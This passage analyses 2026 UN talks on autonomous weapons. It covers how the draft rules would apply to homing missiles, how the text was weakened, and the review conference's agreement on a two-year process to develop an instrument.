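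Many homing missiles could meet these requirements if crews use them carefully. The draft required a means of deactivating the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so an early Harpoon that destroys itself when it finds no target might have complied without a data link. A Brimstone crew can already limit where the missile searches. The rules would have been harder to meet with a Harpoon fired along a bearing with its radar on from the start, or with one that searches until its fuel runs out.

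For these missiles, the draft's main effect would have been to turn some of a navy's own tactics, techniques and procedures into international commitments. The draft also called for effective internal investigations of possible violations of the law of war. Navies might object to these investigations more than to a limit on search area, because they guard the details of how they find ships.

The drafters later weakened parts of the text. On 3 September the chair said he had removed one paragraph because delegates could not agree on how binding its language should be (United Nations, 2026). Austria regretted losing the paragraph's provisions on manufacturing. Türkiye said the next day that it understood "must" in the text to reflect only obligations that each state already has.

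### Two more years of talks

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that, by September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its 128 parties. Campaigners wanted the convention's five-yearly review conference to give negotiators one year to produce a binding protocol.

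The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on Saturday 21 November. It agreed on a two-year process in which government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop" instead.

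Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, although 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The experts can still change how the definition treats homing munitions, because the drafts expressly left room to include or exclude types of weapon later. Brazil could bring back its proposal on time and circumstances, and states with large missile stocks could seek a broader exemption. Either change would again need every state's agreement.
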